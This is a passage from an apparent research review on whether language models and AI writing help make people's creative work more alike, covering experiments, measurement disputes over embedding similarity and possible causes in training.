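The results support a weaker version of the view. An incentive to be original can reduce homogenization, at least for short pitches, but AI users with that incentive still produced less diverse pitches than people with the same incentive and no AI. On some measures, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from zero. Jo and Raghavan expect a stronger incentive to have a larger effect, but they did not test this.

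The experiments can't show how much of the change came from money. The originality groups earned their bonuses for something different from the quality groups, but their task was also worded differently, and only they had to compete for scarce bonuses. A teacher who asked for a distinctive voice without offering a reward might get the same result.

Jo and Raghavan had a language model score each text for technical quality, and the texts written for originality scored somewhat lower. Weaker writing does not seem to explain their greater diversity, however. At every score from 5 to 8 out of 8, AI-assisted pitches written for originality were more varied than other AI-assisted pitches with the same score.

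### How much of the AI's text people keep

Jo and Raghavan measured adoption, the share of each final text that came from the AI. They attributed a ten-word sequence in a story to the AI if it appeared in one of the AI's replies but not in the writer's message that prompted that reply. For the much shorter pitches, they used three-word sequences. This method misses paraphrase, but a second version that compared sentences by meaning ranked the writers in nearly the same order.

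Most people kept either a great deal of the AI's text or very little. The median pitch writer with AI took 87% of the final text from the assistant when the bonus was for quality and 67% when it was for originality. Stories by writers who kept less AI text than the median were generally about as varied as human-only stories, while stories by those who kept more were clearly more alike. In the story experiment, the low adopters still sent the assistant nearly three messages each on average, but they used little of its replies.

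The link between adoption and diversity in this experiment does not establish that keeping less AI text makes a group's work more diverse. The researchers assigned people to have AI or not, but people decided for themselves how much of its text to keep, and those who kept little may have been different writers to begin with. One participant, a novelist, objected to AI in creative writing on principle and would probably have written an unusual story in any group. High adopters also reported more experience writing with AI. To test for a causal effect, researchers would have to assign people at random to keep more or less of the AI's text.

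Adoption doesn't seem to explain all of the bonus's effect. When Jo and Raghavan split the pitch writers into low and high adopters, the pitches written for originality were more diverse in both halves, by about as much as in the whole sample. This split controls for adoption only crudely, but the result suggests that the bonus also changed the parts people wrote themselves.

Most of the added variety seems to have come from people's own writing and editing, and probably not from better prompting. Story writers with the originality bonus spent up to 50% longer composing messages to the AI, without a matching gain in diversity. Pitch writers with that bonus put hardly any extra effort into their messages, yet their pitches were much more varied. The AI's first drafts also resembled one another about equally under both bonuses.

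### AI that supplies the idea

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain*, Dong and Yakura (2026) varied what the AI contributed and offered no reward for originality. They asked 644 people, about half of them native English speakers, to describe four experiences with metaphors, such as sitting through the most boring class they had ever had. Each answer completed the sentences "It feels like ..." and "This is because ...". One group had no AI. In the ideation group, GPT-4o offered five metaphors with explanations before people wrote anything. In the refinement group, people wrote their own metaphor before GPT-4o offered five explanations for it.

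The table shows how similar each metaphor is, on average, to the average embedding of its group's other metaphors on the same topic. Lower numbers mean more diversity.

| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI offered metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI explained the writer's own metaphor | 0.426 | 0.409 |

The metaphors were significantly more alike when AI offered them, but in the refinement group they were about as varied as those written without AI. The design made this second result almost certain, because people in the refinement group finished their metaphors before they saw any suggestion, and the AI then worked only on the explanations. The result is therefore only limited support for keeping people in charge of ideas. It confirms that ideas stay varied if people settle them before the AI makes suggestions, but it can't show whether people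 would keep their own ideas if they were free to change them after seeing the AI's.

The explanations, which the AI could affect, did become more alike. When Dong and Yakura measured each metaphor together with its explanation, the texts in both AI groups were more alike than the human-only ones, with no reliable difference between the two AI groups. Refinement preserved the variety of ideas but not of explanations. Dong and Yakura had told every participant to be novel and avoid clichés, but that instruction alone did not prevent homogenization when the AI supplied the ideas.

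Non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than native speakers without AI, but their lead was too small to detect when AI supplied metaphors. Dong and Yakura say AI erased this advantage, though the evidence is weak because the test of whether the lead had shrunk was not significant (p = 0.284). They also let non-native speakers choose which language to use with the AI, and those who chose their own language tended to produce the most varied metaphors after translation into English. Because participants chose for themselves, this pattern may reflect differences between the people as much as the language they used.

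The experiment also shows why writers who want good ratings might not choose the arrangement that protects diversity. Another 351 people rated the metaphors without knowing how they had been produced. Native-speaking writers' ratings for novelty and surprise rose by nearly 5 points out of 100 when the AI supplied the metaphors, and by about 3 points when it refined their own. When the AI supplied the ideas, both native and non-native speakers also got higher ratings for how well the metaphor fitted and how well they explained it, but with refinement only native speakers reliably did.

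In one large experiment, AI examples sometimes made people's ideas more diverse rather than less. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, asked more than 800 people from over 40 countries to think of creative uses for everyday objects after reading examples. In some groups all the examples came from earlier participants, and in others some came from ChatGPT. Each group's answers then became examples for later members of the same group. When a large share of the examples came from ChatGPT, the ideas became more diverse as a collection but no more creative individually. A small share of AI examples did not increase diversity.

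This result is compatible with Dong and Yakura's because the two experiments compared AI ideas with different things. Dong and Yakura's comparison group saw no ideas. In the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, everyone saw other ideas first, and the people without AI examples read and reused ideas from their own small group. Adding ChatGPT's ideas brought in material from outside that group. Whether AI ideas widen or narrow a collection may therefore depend on what people would otherwise have drawn on. This is a problem for the rule that AI should never supply ideas, but the experiment does not show what happens when everyone asks a chatbot for help with their own task.

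### Where in the process a person contributes

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, from October 2026, reports experiments on which step of a writing task a person should handle when AI does the rest. Each story went through a chain of six stages. One contributor planned it, another wrote it, and two rounds followed in which one contributor gave feedback and another revised the story. Some chains had only people, some had only AI, and in the rest people took one role and AI did everything else. After removing contributions they suspected were AI-written, the researchers had 333 human contributors and 427 stories.

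Diversity here is 1 minus the average similarity between stories written in response to the same prompt. All-human stories scored 0.53 and all-AI stories 0.19. The final stories from mixed chains all scored lower than the all-human ones, with 0.40 when people revised, 0.36 when a person planned, 0.28 when a person wrote the draft, and 0.21 when people only gave feedback. The feedback-only stories were not detectably more diverse than the all-AI ones.

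The comparison between planning and drafting supports the view that it matters who supplies the ideas. After the first draft, stories that began with a human plan were about as varied as stories a person had drafted from an AI plan. After the AI revised both sets twice, the stories with human plans had lost about half as much diversity as the other set. This is probably because AI revisers tended to keep the existing plot and change its wording, which would preserve a person's plot but not their distinctive phrasing.

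But people also added much variety when AI had supplied both the plan and the draft. The human revisers often cut or changed parts of the plot, and no AI rewrote the stories afterwards. This fits Jo and Raghavan's finding that AI-assisted texts became more varied as people edited them. Who makes the final revisions can therefore matter as much as who supplies the ideas. Human revision may lower quality, since the stories people revised had the lowest average creativity rating of the four mixed arrangements (4.54 out of 7, against 5.10 for all-AI stories), although the difference was not statistically significant.

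These figures come with two cautions. Each chain had two rounds of revision, so the stories with human reviewers had two human contributors, while those with a human planner had one. The AI throughout was GPT-4 Turbo, which is several generations old. A newer model might follow human feedback more closely, which would make the reviewer's role more useful.

### More varied help

If people's work converges because they all get the same suggestions, another remedy is to vary the suggestions without changing people's role. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, argue that Doshi and Hauser's result came from sending GPT-4 one fixed instruction. They repeated the design with plots from a model told to write as each of ten imaginary people, or personas, such as a technology-loving Caribbean comedy writer. On a scale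 of 0 to 100, plots from different personas had an average similarity of 83, compared with 91 for plots made with Doshi and Hauser's instruction.

Wan and Kalman analysed 97 stories. Those written with access to persona plots were no more alike than human-only stories, and if anything slightly less so. The sample was a third the size of Doshi and Hauser's, so the study could have missed a small effect in either direction, but it still provides evidence against an effect as large as theirs. The p-values Wan and Kalman report imply a 95% confidence interval for the change in similarity of about −1.4 to +0.4 points for writers offered one plot and about −1.3 to +0.6 for those offered five. Doshi and Hauser's increases of 0.87 and 0.72 points lie outside these ranges.

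The experiment had no group of writers who got plots from the original fixed instruction, so the difference between the two studies could also come from the participants, the newer model or the choice of topic. A fixed instruction can't be the whole explanation, because Anderson and colleagues let people write their own requests and still found more similar ideas, although most participants began by pasting in the same task description.

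Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, tried giving some writers two assistants. They analysed essays by 247 people, who each wrote one argumentative and one creative piece. Some had no AI, some had either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and some had both models in different roles. For creative essays, for example, one model commented on imagination and voice and the other on structure. The assistants gave short feedback and did not write the essays.

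The average similarity between the essays' key points was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The increase with one assistant was significant (p = 0.033), but the difference between one and two assistants was not (p = 0.065), so the experiment doesn't establish that a second assistant helps. The second assistant also differed from the first in both model and role, so any benefit couldn't be attributed to one or the other. People with two assistants more often said they felt overwhelmed or confused.

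Users can also change what they ask for. Inoshita and colleagues had GPT-5 mini revise their student essays under three separate instructions. They told it simply to improve the essay, to rewrite it in its own way, or to strengthen the argument, add counterarguments and link the paragraphs more clearly. GPT-5 then scored every essay on several features, including depth of argument, which is the number of reasoning steps connecting the claims to the evidence.

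Variation in argument depth fell by about half under the two vaguer instructions but rose by 89% under the detailed one. The instruction made less difference to other features. Under all three instructions, the organisation of the essays became more uniform, and their overall profile of scores ended up much closer to that of the model's own essays than to that of the students' originals.

Some of this convergence came from improving weak essays. When the model was asked only to improve the essays, the third with the weakest links between their parts rose from an average of 2.1 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, while the best third rose from 3.5 to 4.1. The greater variation in argument depth doesn't mean that the arguments themselves were more varied. If a thousand students used the detailed instruction, the model could add the same counterargument to every essay, and their depth scores could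 still vary widely.

Khan and Wester (2026), in *Seeing the Hivemind*, propose a tool that shows people which ideas are common. It asks a model for 12 answers to the user's request and displays them on a map, with a yellow area where similar answers cluster. A slider makes the model write something further from that area. Sixteen people rated finished texts from the tool and from ordinary settings, and found the texts from the tool's strongest setting more useful and coherent. They did not write anything with the tool, so the study can't show whether it would make people's work more varied. Before the yellow area was explained, six of the 16 thought it marked the best answers, and only four understood that it marked the common ones. People who mistake common answers for the best ones could use the tool to choose more common ideas.

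### How far paid tasks resemble real stakes

Most participants in these experiments were paid online workers who wrote for a few minutes to half an hour. Jo and Raghavan argue that earlier studies of this kind may overstate homogenization, because a participant with nothing to gain from originality may accept the first suggestion in order to finish quickly. Applicants to a selective college, by contrast, have a strong reason to make their essays stand out.

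The stakes in Jo and Raghavan's own experiments were much lower. A pitch writer in the quality group could expect at most an extra $2, and nobody's reputation depended on the result. In the end everyone received the same small bonus, but participants learned this only after they had finished, so it can't have affected their writing. They were also practised at online tasks, each having completed at least 500. People writing under their own names about things they care about might well change more of the AI's text than these participants did.

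But real stakes don't always favour originality. An employee writing a routine product description needs to meet a standard, often quickly, and gains little from sounding different from colleagues. This resembles Jo and Raghavan's quality groups, in which the AI-assisted texts were more alike than human-only texts on 12 of 14 tests. The stories in their first experiment also became more varied as the session went on, and people who use AI mainly to save time are likely to stop editing sooner. The experiments could therefore understate homogenization in much everyday writing.

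Even strong competition may not prevent convergence. Jo and Raghavan cite a study of college admissions essays, where applicants have a great deal to gain from standing out. The study found that surface features of the language had converged since language models came into wide use. It is still unknown whether the stories applicants tell about themselves have also converged.

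## The view that measured sameness is partly an artefact of measurement

Other researchers accept that language models often give similar answers but doubt that the usual measurements show how similar those answers are. Any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, all of which raises an embedding-based similarity score. On this view, researchers can mistake ordinary overlap for a shortage of ideas.

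The criticism mostly concerns what models write by themselves, but it also matters for people who use them. Users could keep their collective work varied by choosing different chatbots, but only if those chatbots offer different ideas.

### The Artificial Hivemind

The dispute is mainly about *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a study of real requests. The researchers started with WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, and picked out 26,070 requests with many acceptable answers, such as a request for a motto or a short advertisement. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models, and each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1.

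The researchers then used embeddings to calculate the mean pairwise similarity of each set of 50 answers. Among the 25 models they report on in detail, this mean was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. For comparison, pairs drawn at random from the whole collection of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues found that, of the 1,250 answers the 25 models gave to each request, the 50 most similar came from about eight different models on average.

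Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. They reduced the embeddings of all 1,250 answers to two dimensions and plotted them. The plot seemed to show two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver. They call the overall pattern an "Artificial Hivemind" and warn that repeated exposure to such similar text could make human thought more uniform.

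### Why a similarity score needs a null

Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined these claims with new answers from 15 models and the original answers of 43 models, shared by Jiang and colleagues. They mainly object that 0.8 looks high only because the original study compared it with randomly paired answers, which almost always respond to different requests. For example, one might introduce an invented religion and the other explain what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. However original a writer is, their answers to the same request will be more alike than these if they stay on topic.

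A stricter baseline is the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found such pairs in two ways. For 15 requests, a language model labelled the main idea of each answer. For 50 requests, an algorithm grouped the answers by their embeddings, and the researchers paired answers from different groups. The table compares these pairs with unrelated answers and with figures from the original study.

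| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | almost none | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labelled by a model) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (grouped by embedding) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, answers from one model, whatever their ideas | – | 81% | 61% |

The threshold of 0.8 is far above the usual similarity of unrelated answers but only about 0.1 above that of answers with different ideas. Between a fifth and a third of the pairs with different ideas score above it, so a score above 0.8 doesn't show that two answers share an idea. Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured comes from the answers responding to the same request.

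Some of the measured sameness is not an artefact of measurement. The original study's pairs passed the threshold 1.9 times as often as different-idea pairs by one method and 3.1 times as often by the other. These ratios are rough because the 61% comes from single models' answers under min-p sampling, a way of choosing words designed to increase variety, while the different-idea pairs come from a pool of many models' answers. Jiang and colleagues' chart of the min-p results also seems to show averages for whole sets of answers, not individual pairs, which would make the comparison even rougher.

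The excess is also hard to interpret, because it would appear in human answers too. If 50 people wrote metaphors about time, several would probably choose a river, and those pairs would raise the group's similarity above a null containing only different ideas. The excess shows that models often repeat an idea, but not that they do so more often than people. To compare the two, researchers need people's answers to the same requests, scored in the same way. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for three prompts, but did not use them because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

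The finding about the 50 most similar answers has the same gap, because nobody knows how many of 25 truly different writers would be represented in such a set. All 50 answers would come from one model if every model wrote in a completely distinct way, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. The observed number, eight, lies between these extremes.

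Another version of Jiang and colleagues' paper is more cautious than the one Schaeffer and colleagues quote. It describes the two clusters as regions of the plot and calls the random pairs a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. This removes part of the disagreement about wording, but this version still lacks the human answers.

Qiu and colleagues allow for the shared request in another way, by comparing the distance between two models' answers with the distance between one model's own answers:

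*N* = (*D*random − *D*inter) / (*D*random − *D*intra)

Here *D*random is the average distance between answers paired at random across all requests and models, *D*inter is the distance between different models' answers to the same request, and *D*intra is the distance between one model's answers to the same request. *N* is 1 when two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, and 0 when their answers are no closer than random pairs. Measured with embeddings, the three distances for 18 recent models were 0.895, 0.176 and 0.101, so *N* is about 0.91. But *N* was only 0.34 for shared wording and about 0.1 for the way answers open and close.

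By this method, switching models changes the wording much more than the overall meaning. But embeddings can overstate how much meaning two answers share. One pair of answers had an embedding similarity of 0.85, yet human raters gave it only 3 out of 5 for similarity of meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

Qiu and colleagues also compared models released between 2024 and 2026. On most of the measures that changed significantly, each model's answers became more alike, while answers from different models grew further apart. But the overall meaning of different models' answers, as measured by embeddings, converged, so a study that used only embeddings would have missed the growing differences. The analysis includes no human answers, so it too cannot show whether models are more alike than people are.

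### Time as a river

Schaeffer and colleagues also checked whether the metaphors about time really formed two clusters. A two-dimensional plot of their own data kept only 25–41% of the variation in the embeddings, depending on the topic and the embedding model, so answers that appear close together in such a plot may be far apart in the full data. They then applied three clustering methods to the full embeddings. One found between 22 and 41 clusters per topic in their new answers and more than 40 in the original ones. The other methods found fewer, sometimes only four or five in the original answers, but none of the three indicated two clusters.

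Different phrasings of one metaphor can form separate groups, so these groups are not necessarily separate ideas. A better test is to count what each answer compares time to. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label these comparisons from the text alone. A river appeared in 80.5% of their 750 answers and in 90.2% of the 2,150 original answers they examined. The weaver, supposedly the centre of the second cluster, appeared in only 13.6% and 3.3%.

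Jiang and colleagues were therefore wrong to describe two main metaphors, but correcting this does not make the models look much more varied, because they had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. The effective number of metaphors in the new answers was 6.2, but this is partly because 132 answers, mostly from five of the 15 models, listed several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number was 1.86, and 85% used the river.

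Schaeffer and colleagues think the rare metaphors matter for finding a remedy. If models could produce only two ideas, developers would have to change the models to get a third. Since other ideas already appear now and then, a different request might produce them more often.

The example was also unusually favourable to the original claim. Schaeffer and colleagues chose 11 other topics in advance, including love, silence, food and the Internet. Time was the least diverse of the 12 topics when they measured each model's answers separately, and the third least diverse when they pooled all the models. When they counted ideas, it was the second least diverse. The river's share is therefore weak evidence of how concentrated answers are on other subjects.

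Still, individual models also repeated themselves on topics other than time. Across all 12 topics, the average similarity between one model's answers was 0.805, close to what Jiang and colleagues had found with different requests and mostly older models. On this measure, newer models' answers were not noticeably more varied.

Whether 80% or 90% is too high also depends on what people would write. People have compared time to a river since at least the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so the models may have learned a human preference accurately. Some requests have few natural answers, and people asked to complete "as busy as a" would often repeat one another too.

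### Asking for something less obvious

Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling and found that the answers stayed very similar. They concluded, in the wording that Schaeffer and colleagues criticise, that developers needed to change how models are trained. In the more cautious version, they describe sampling methods and training as parts of the solution, and say that a change in training would save users from having to choose settings.

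Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the stronger conclusion does not follow. The failure of one sampling method, min-p, is not evidence about other things people can do without retraining a model, and the original study did not test any change in training. Min-p was also a poor test case, because when Schaeffer and two others reanalysed human ratings that the method's developers had collected, they found no sign that it increased diversity.

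The simplest alternative is to change the request. Schaeffer and colleagues chose five new wordings before seeing any results. In one, they asked for a "creative" metaphor. In another, they told the model to write as a poet known for startling images, and in a third, to work out what most models would write and then do something else. They compared each wording with the plain request on 12 topics, using three measures at each of three levels (within models, between models and across the whole pool). Each wording scored higher than the plain request in 80–92% of its 108 comparisons.

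The poet instruction had the largest effect, raising the effective rank of the pooled answers from 44 to 120. Effective rank estimates how many independent directions the answers' embeddings vary in. Longer answers can't explain the increase, because the poet instruction produced the shortest answers.

The evidence that the models produced more ideas is weaker. Under the strongest wordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could assign to a single idea. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. The labelling model also could not classify between 39% and 45% of answers, up from 20%, which makes both results harder to trust. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure whether the new metaphors were good.

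Prompting can therefore make a model produce its most common idea less often, which undermines the claim that only retraining can help. But studies have not shown that it makes a model's ideas as varied as those of a group of people.

### Models and people on the same task

Some studies do include people. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. Both groups listed unusual uses for objects such as a fork or a hammer, wrote a chain of words in which each word was suggested by the one before, and named ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. A revised version appeared in PNAS Nexus as *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026).

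Models from one developer may resemble one another because they share training data or methods, so the researchers limited the main comparison to seven models, each from a different developer. The table gives the average distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between two models' answers and between two people's answers. A higher number means more variety.

| Test | Seven models | 102 people |
|---|---|---|
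| Unusual uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' answers were much more alike than people's on every test, although individual models and people scored about equally well for originality. This answers the objection that there is no baseline for comparison, because both groups had the same task and a shared topic can't explain the gap.

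Wenger and Kenett also considered whether the models' answers were similar only in form. They changed the instructions until the models' suggested uses were about as short as people's, then repeated the analysis with one-word uses only. The distances rose to 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, which cut the gap from 0.28 to 0.14. Form may therefore account for a good part of the original gap on this test, but the models' answers were still clearly less varied. The other two tests ask for single words, either a set number or up to 20, so phrasing has little effect on them.

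The human answers in Wenger and Kenett's study came from an online survey, and some participants could have used AI despite the researchers' checks. Wenger and Kenett compared these answers with ones that others had collected in person before chatbots became common. The older answers were about as varied, so hidden AI use probably did not distort the human results much.

Asking models to be more creative made their answers only somewhat more varied. The most emphatic instruction, which promised the model $200 for the highest score, raised the distance between models' answers on the uses test from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 for people. An instruction to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.492, almost as much as a milder request for imaginative answers (0.503). Some of the gain may therefore come from changing the default instruction at all, rather than from asking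 for creativity.

The main limits are that the central comparison included only seven models, all from before 2025, and that listing uses for a fork is unlike most of what people ask chatbots to do.

College admissions essays are closer to ordinary writing. In *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, Moon, Green and Kushlev analysed 2,200 essays by applicants and by GPT-4. They measured the diversity growth rate, which is how much new meaning each additional essay adds to a collection. This measure does not depend on a threshold such as 0.8.

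An early analysis from the same project, *Human-Generated Content Achieves More Divergence than LLM-Generated Content* (2024), shows how such a measure works. The researchers repeatedly drew between 2 and 34 essays at random and scored how widely the meanings in each draw ranged. They then subtracted the average score of a single essay and fitted a curve to the gain:

gain = *a* + *b* × ln *n*

In this formula, *n* is the number of essays and *b* is how fast variety grows as the collection gets larger. For essays by randomly chosen applicants, *a* was 3.00 and *b* was 0.59, compared with 0.54 and 0.04 for GPT-4's essays. With 34 essays, the curve gives a gain of about 5.1 points for applicants and 0.7 for GPT-4. Doubling the number of essays adds about 0.4 points to the applicants' collection and 0.03 to GPT-4's. Single essays barely differed, with average scores of 830 and 827, so comparing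 one human essay with one GPT-4 essay would give a reader little reason to expect such a gap.

In the full study, the gap widened as the researchers added essays, and it persisted when they changed GPT-4's prompts and settings. The study includes a human comparison on a realistic task, but the comparison is between many people and one model answering repeatedly, so it can't show whether essays from several models would have been more varied. Applicants also write about their own lives, whereas a model has no such material unless the prompt provides it. A student who gave GPT-4 personal details might get a more distinctive essay than those in the study.

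*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what Schaeffer and colleagues asked for. It used 390 ordinary requests, 30 in each of 13 languages, from a public dataset in which volunteers had written their own answers, usually about three per request. The researchers had 23 models answer every request 50 times and measured similarity with the same embedding model that Jiang and colleagues used.

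Answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.657 when they came from two people, 0.750 from two different models, and 0.857 from the same model. The figure for people supports part of the measurement objection, because it is far above the 0.11 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for unrelated answers. If unrelated answers in this dataset would also score about 0.11, then roughly 85% of the similarity above that baseline between different models also appears between people.

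But models' answers were still more alike than people's in 12 of the 13 languages, and the overall difference of 0.093 in similarity between pairs of models and pairs of people was statistically reliable. In Basque, people's answers were more alike. Some of the smallest models wrote incoherent text in languages they handled badly, which lowers their similarity without making them more creative.

### The effect of length

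The models' answers in this dataset were about four times as long as people's, and length alone can change a similarity score. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. The comments and their authors stayed the same, but with one embedding model the mean pairwise similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. With a second model it rose from 0.452 to 0.612, and with a third it changed little.

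A study that compares long AI texts with short human ones could therefore find a difference in similarity even if the ideas were equally varied. The same problem arises in comparisons over time if people start writing longer or shorter texts. Liu and Shu recommend comparing texts only with others of similar length. They also suggest a placebo test, in which researchers replace each text with a random one of about the same length. If the supposed effect remains, length probably explains it.

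Davey and colleagues tested whether length affected the results by cutting every answer to 500 characters. With a second embedding model, the gap between one model's repeated answers and different people's answers fell only from 0.143 to 0.134. A measure based on short strings of letters, which uses no embeddings, gave almost the same gap before and after the cut. So length does not explain why a single model repeats itself more than a group of people does.

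The researchers did not repeat these checks for different models. The gap of 0.093 between pairs of models and pairs of people is the fairer comparison because both sides include several sources, but it still depends on one embedding model and on answers of unequal length. Davey and colleagues defend the other comparison by arguing that most people hear from many other people but consult the same model. That is a good reason to study how much one model repeats itself, but it does not show whether different models produce the same ideas.

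### One-word answers

Comparing single words by exact match avoids both embeddings and differences in length. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts, eight times each. Ninety-five of the prompts asked for a member of a category, such as a tree or a tool, and the other just asked the model to pick a word.

Oak made up 95% of the trees the models named, hammer 95% of the tools and rose 92% of the flowers. In 28 of the 96 prompts, one answer took at least 80%. When the models could pick any word, 46% of their answers were "serendipity". The one-word limit did not cause this concentration. When Parikh let the models answer at any length, oak still led 95% of the replies about trees.

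Parikh first compared these figures with what word frequency alone would produce. If models had chosen from the same lists of answers in proportion to each word's frequency in English, the top answer's share would have averaged 12%. Its actual share was 63%.

For a human comparison, Parikh used published surveys from around 2004 in which American students listed members of a category. In the 20 categories that both sources cover, the most common first answer made up an average of 36% of people's first answers and 69% of models'. Models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. Only 31% of the students named an oak as their first tree. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of the students, but models gave that answer only three times in 828.

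The largest exception was countries. Two-thirds of the students named the United States, where they lived, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others. People who live in the same place can also converge on an answer, and a model trained on text from many countries may be less likely to do so.

Counting eight answers from each model could exaggerate the agreement between models, because each person gave only one first answer. Parikh therefore also gave each model a single vote in the 14 categories with full human data. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. This is good evidence that different models tend to give the same answers, and that their agreement does not come from embeddings.

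The human comparison is less exact. The students listed as many examples as they could, while each model had to choose one. Small changes in wording can also matter. Diamond made up 30% of the models' answers when Parikh asked for a gemstone but 88% when the prompt said "precious stone". For the six categories where the surveys' wording differed, Parikh used that wording with a smaller set of 44 models, and does not present the comparison as a matched experiment. The task also gives no reason to be original, so it can't show how varied the models' stories or business proposals would be.

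Asking for something unusual changed the models' most common answers. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits, compared with four for the plain request. But 78% of the answers were durian or rambutan, although someone who saw only one model's reply might think durian was an original choice.

### Experiments that carry their own baseline

The missing null is a problem for studies that look only at models. It does not affect randomized experiments on AI-assisted writing in the same way, because these include people who did the same task without AI. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, for example, any similarity caused by the assignment raised every group's scores, so it can't explain why the AI-assisted stories were more alike than the unassisted ones. Padmakumar and He have a similar baseline of essays that people wrote on the same questions without a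 model.

A comparison group doesn't solve every problem of measurement. If AI help makes texts longer, for example, length can still affect the result.

Correcting the measure can also introduce errors. Many embedding models give even unrelated texts high similarity, so some researchers subtract the average embedding of all the texts from each text's embedding and rescale the results to the same length. Liu and Shu tested this correction on Doshi and Hauser's experiment and found that it can reverse a real effect, making the more similar group of stories look like the more varied one.

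## Where the sameness in models comes from

On many tasks, language models repeat their own ideas and one another's more than people do. This repetition could come from the text they are trained on, the post-training that turns them into assistants, or the way they sample words when generating an answer. The remedy depends on the cause, because users can reword their requests and service operators can change the sampling settings, but only developers can change the training.

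Researchers have mostly blamed post-training for the sameness, because base models give more varied answers. Work from 2026 suggests that base models already lean towards particular answers and that post-training makes these answers dominate.

### What base models learn from text

Companies train their base models on much of the same public text, so these models should learn many of the same associations, such as time with a river, even before post-training.

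Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, looked for such tendencies by having three small base models complete metaphors for time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. With a plain opening, the metaphors varied, and time was sometimes a rubber band or a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as an assistant might, 87% of Llama 3.1's metaphors for time used a river, while 85% of Olmo 3's and 76% of Qwen3's used a thief.

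They also tested whether supervised tuning, the stage of post-training that uses sample answers, can create a favourite. They tuned the Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about other subjects. Most of the five topics still had one leading comparison, although none of the examples contained it. Next, they added a single metaphor for each topic:

- If it used the comparison that was already the most common, that comparison's share rose to between 48% and 92%.
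- If it used the sixth most common, the share reached only 1–12%.
- If it used an implausible food comparison, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not pick it up. Nearly half its metaphors for time still used a river.

Supervised tuning can introduce sameness, not just reveal and amplify it as Fortier and colleagues conclude. The model learned the sandwich answer after five to seven copies of the example. Developers tune assistants on far larger sets, in which an odd answer could easily appear more than seven times.

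These base models may also have learned from chatbot text. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting because its training text contained more assistant-style writing. If so, "Sure! Happy to help." may partly call up text that earlier chatbots wrote, and some of the sameness in new base models may come from the post-training of older models.

Parikh found similar leanings in base models' one-word answers. For each of 96 categories, he took about six of the most common answers from current models and checked how base models ranked them. The base models put the overall favourite first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance.

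### Learning from other models' answers

In supervised tuning, a model learns to imitate sample answers. If nine in ten samples about time compare it to a river, a model that imitates them perfectly will do so nine times in ten. Developers often have other models write the samples, so the new model can inherit their narrow range. Two companies that use the same model to write samples may also end up with similar models. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work in which rare patterns gradually disappeared as models trained repeatedly on model-written text.

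One study compares versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The Think version, which reasons before answering, was trained on about 2.3 million examples written by two models. After this training, its answers had lost 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning, on average across 15 tasks. The Instruct version was trained on a broader set of sources, and its answers were 38% less diverse than the base model's at the same stage.

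This suggests that using more teachers helps, but the two sets of examples also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of teachers. Training for the Instruct version also started from the already narrowed Think version. The study therefore shows a model regaining variety after training on broader data, but does not show whether such data would have prevented the loss.

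Parikh found that supervised tuning seems to have given one model a favourite word, "serendipity". When asked to pick any word, the base version of Olmo 3.1 32B never gave "serendipity" in 199 attempts. After supervised tuning, it was the most common answer, at 14%. The tuning data included made-up conversations in which a tool returned random words, most often "serendipity". Parikh did not retrain the model without those examples, so the link is only a correlation.

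### The mathematics of preference training

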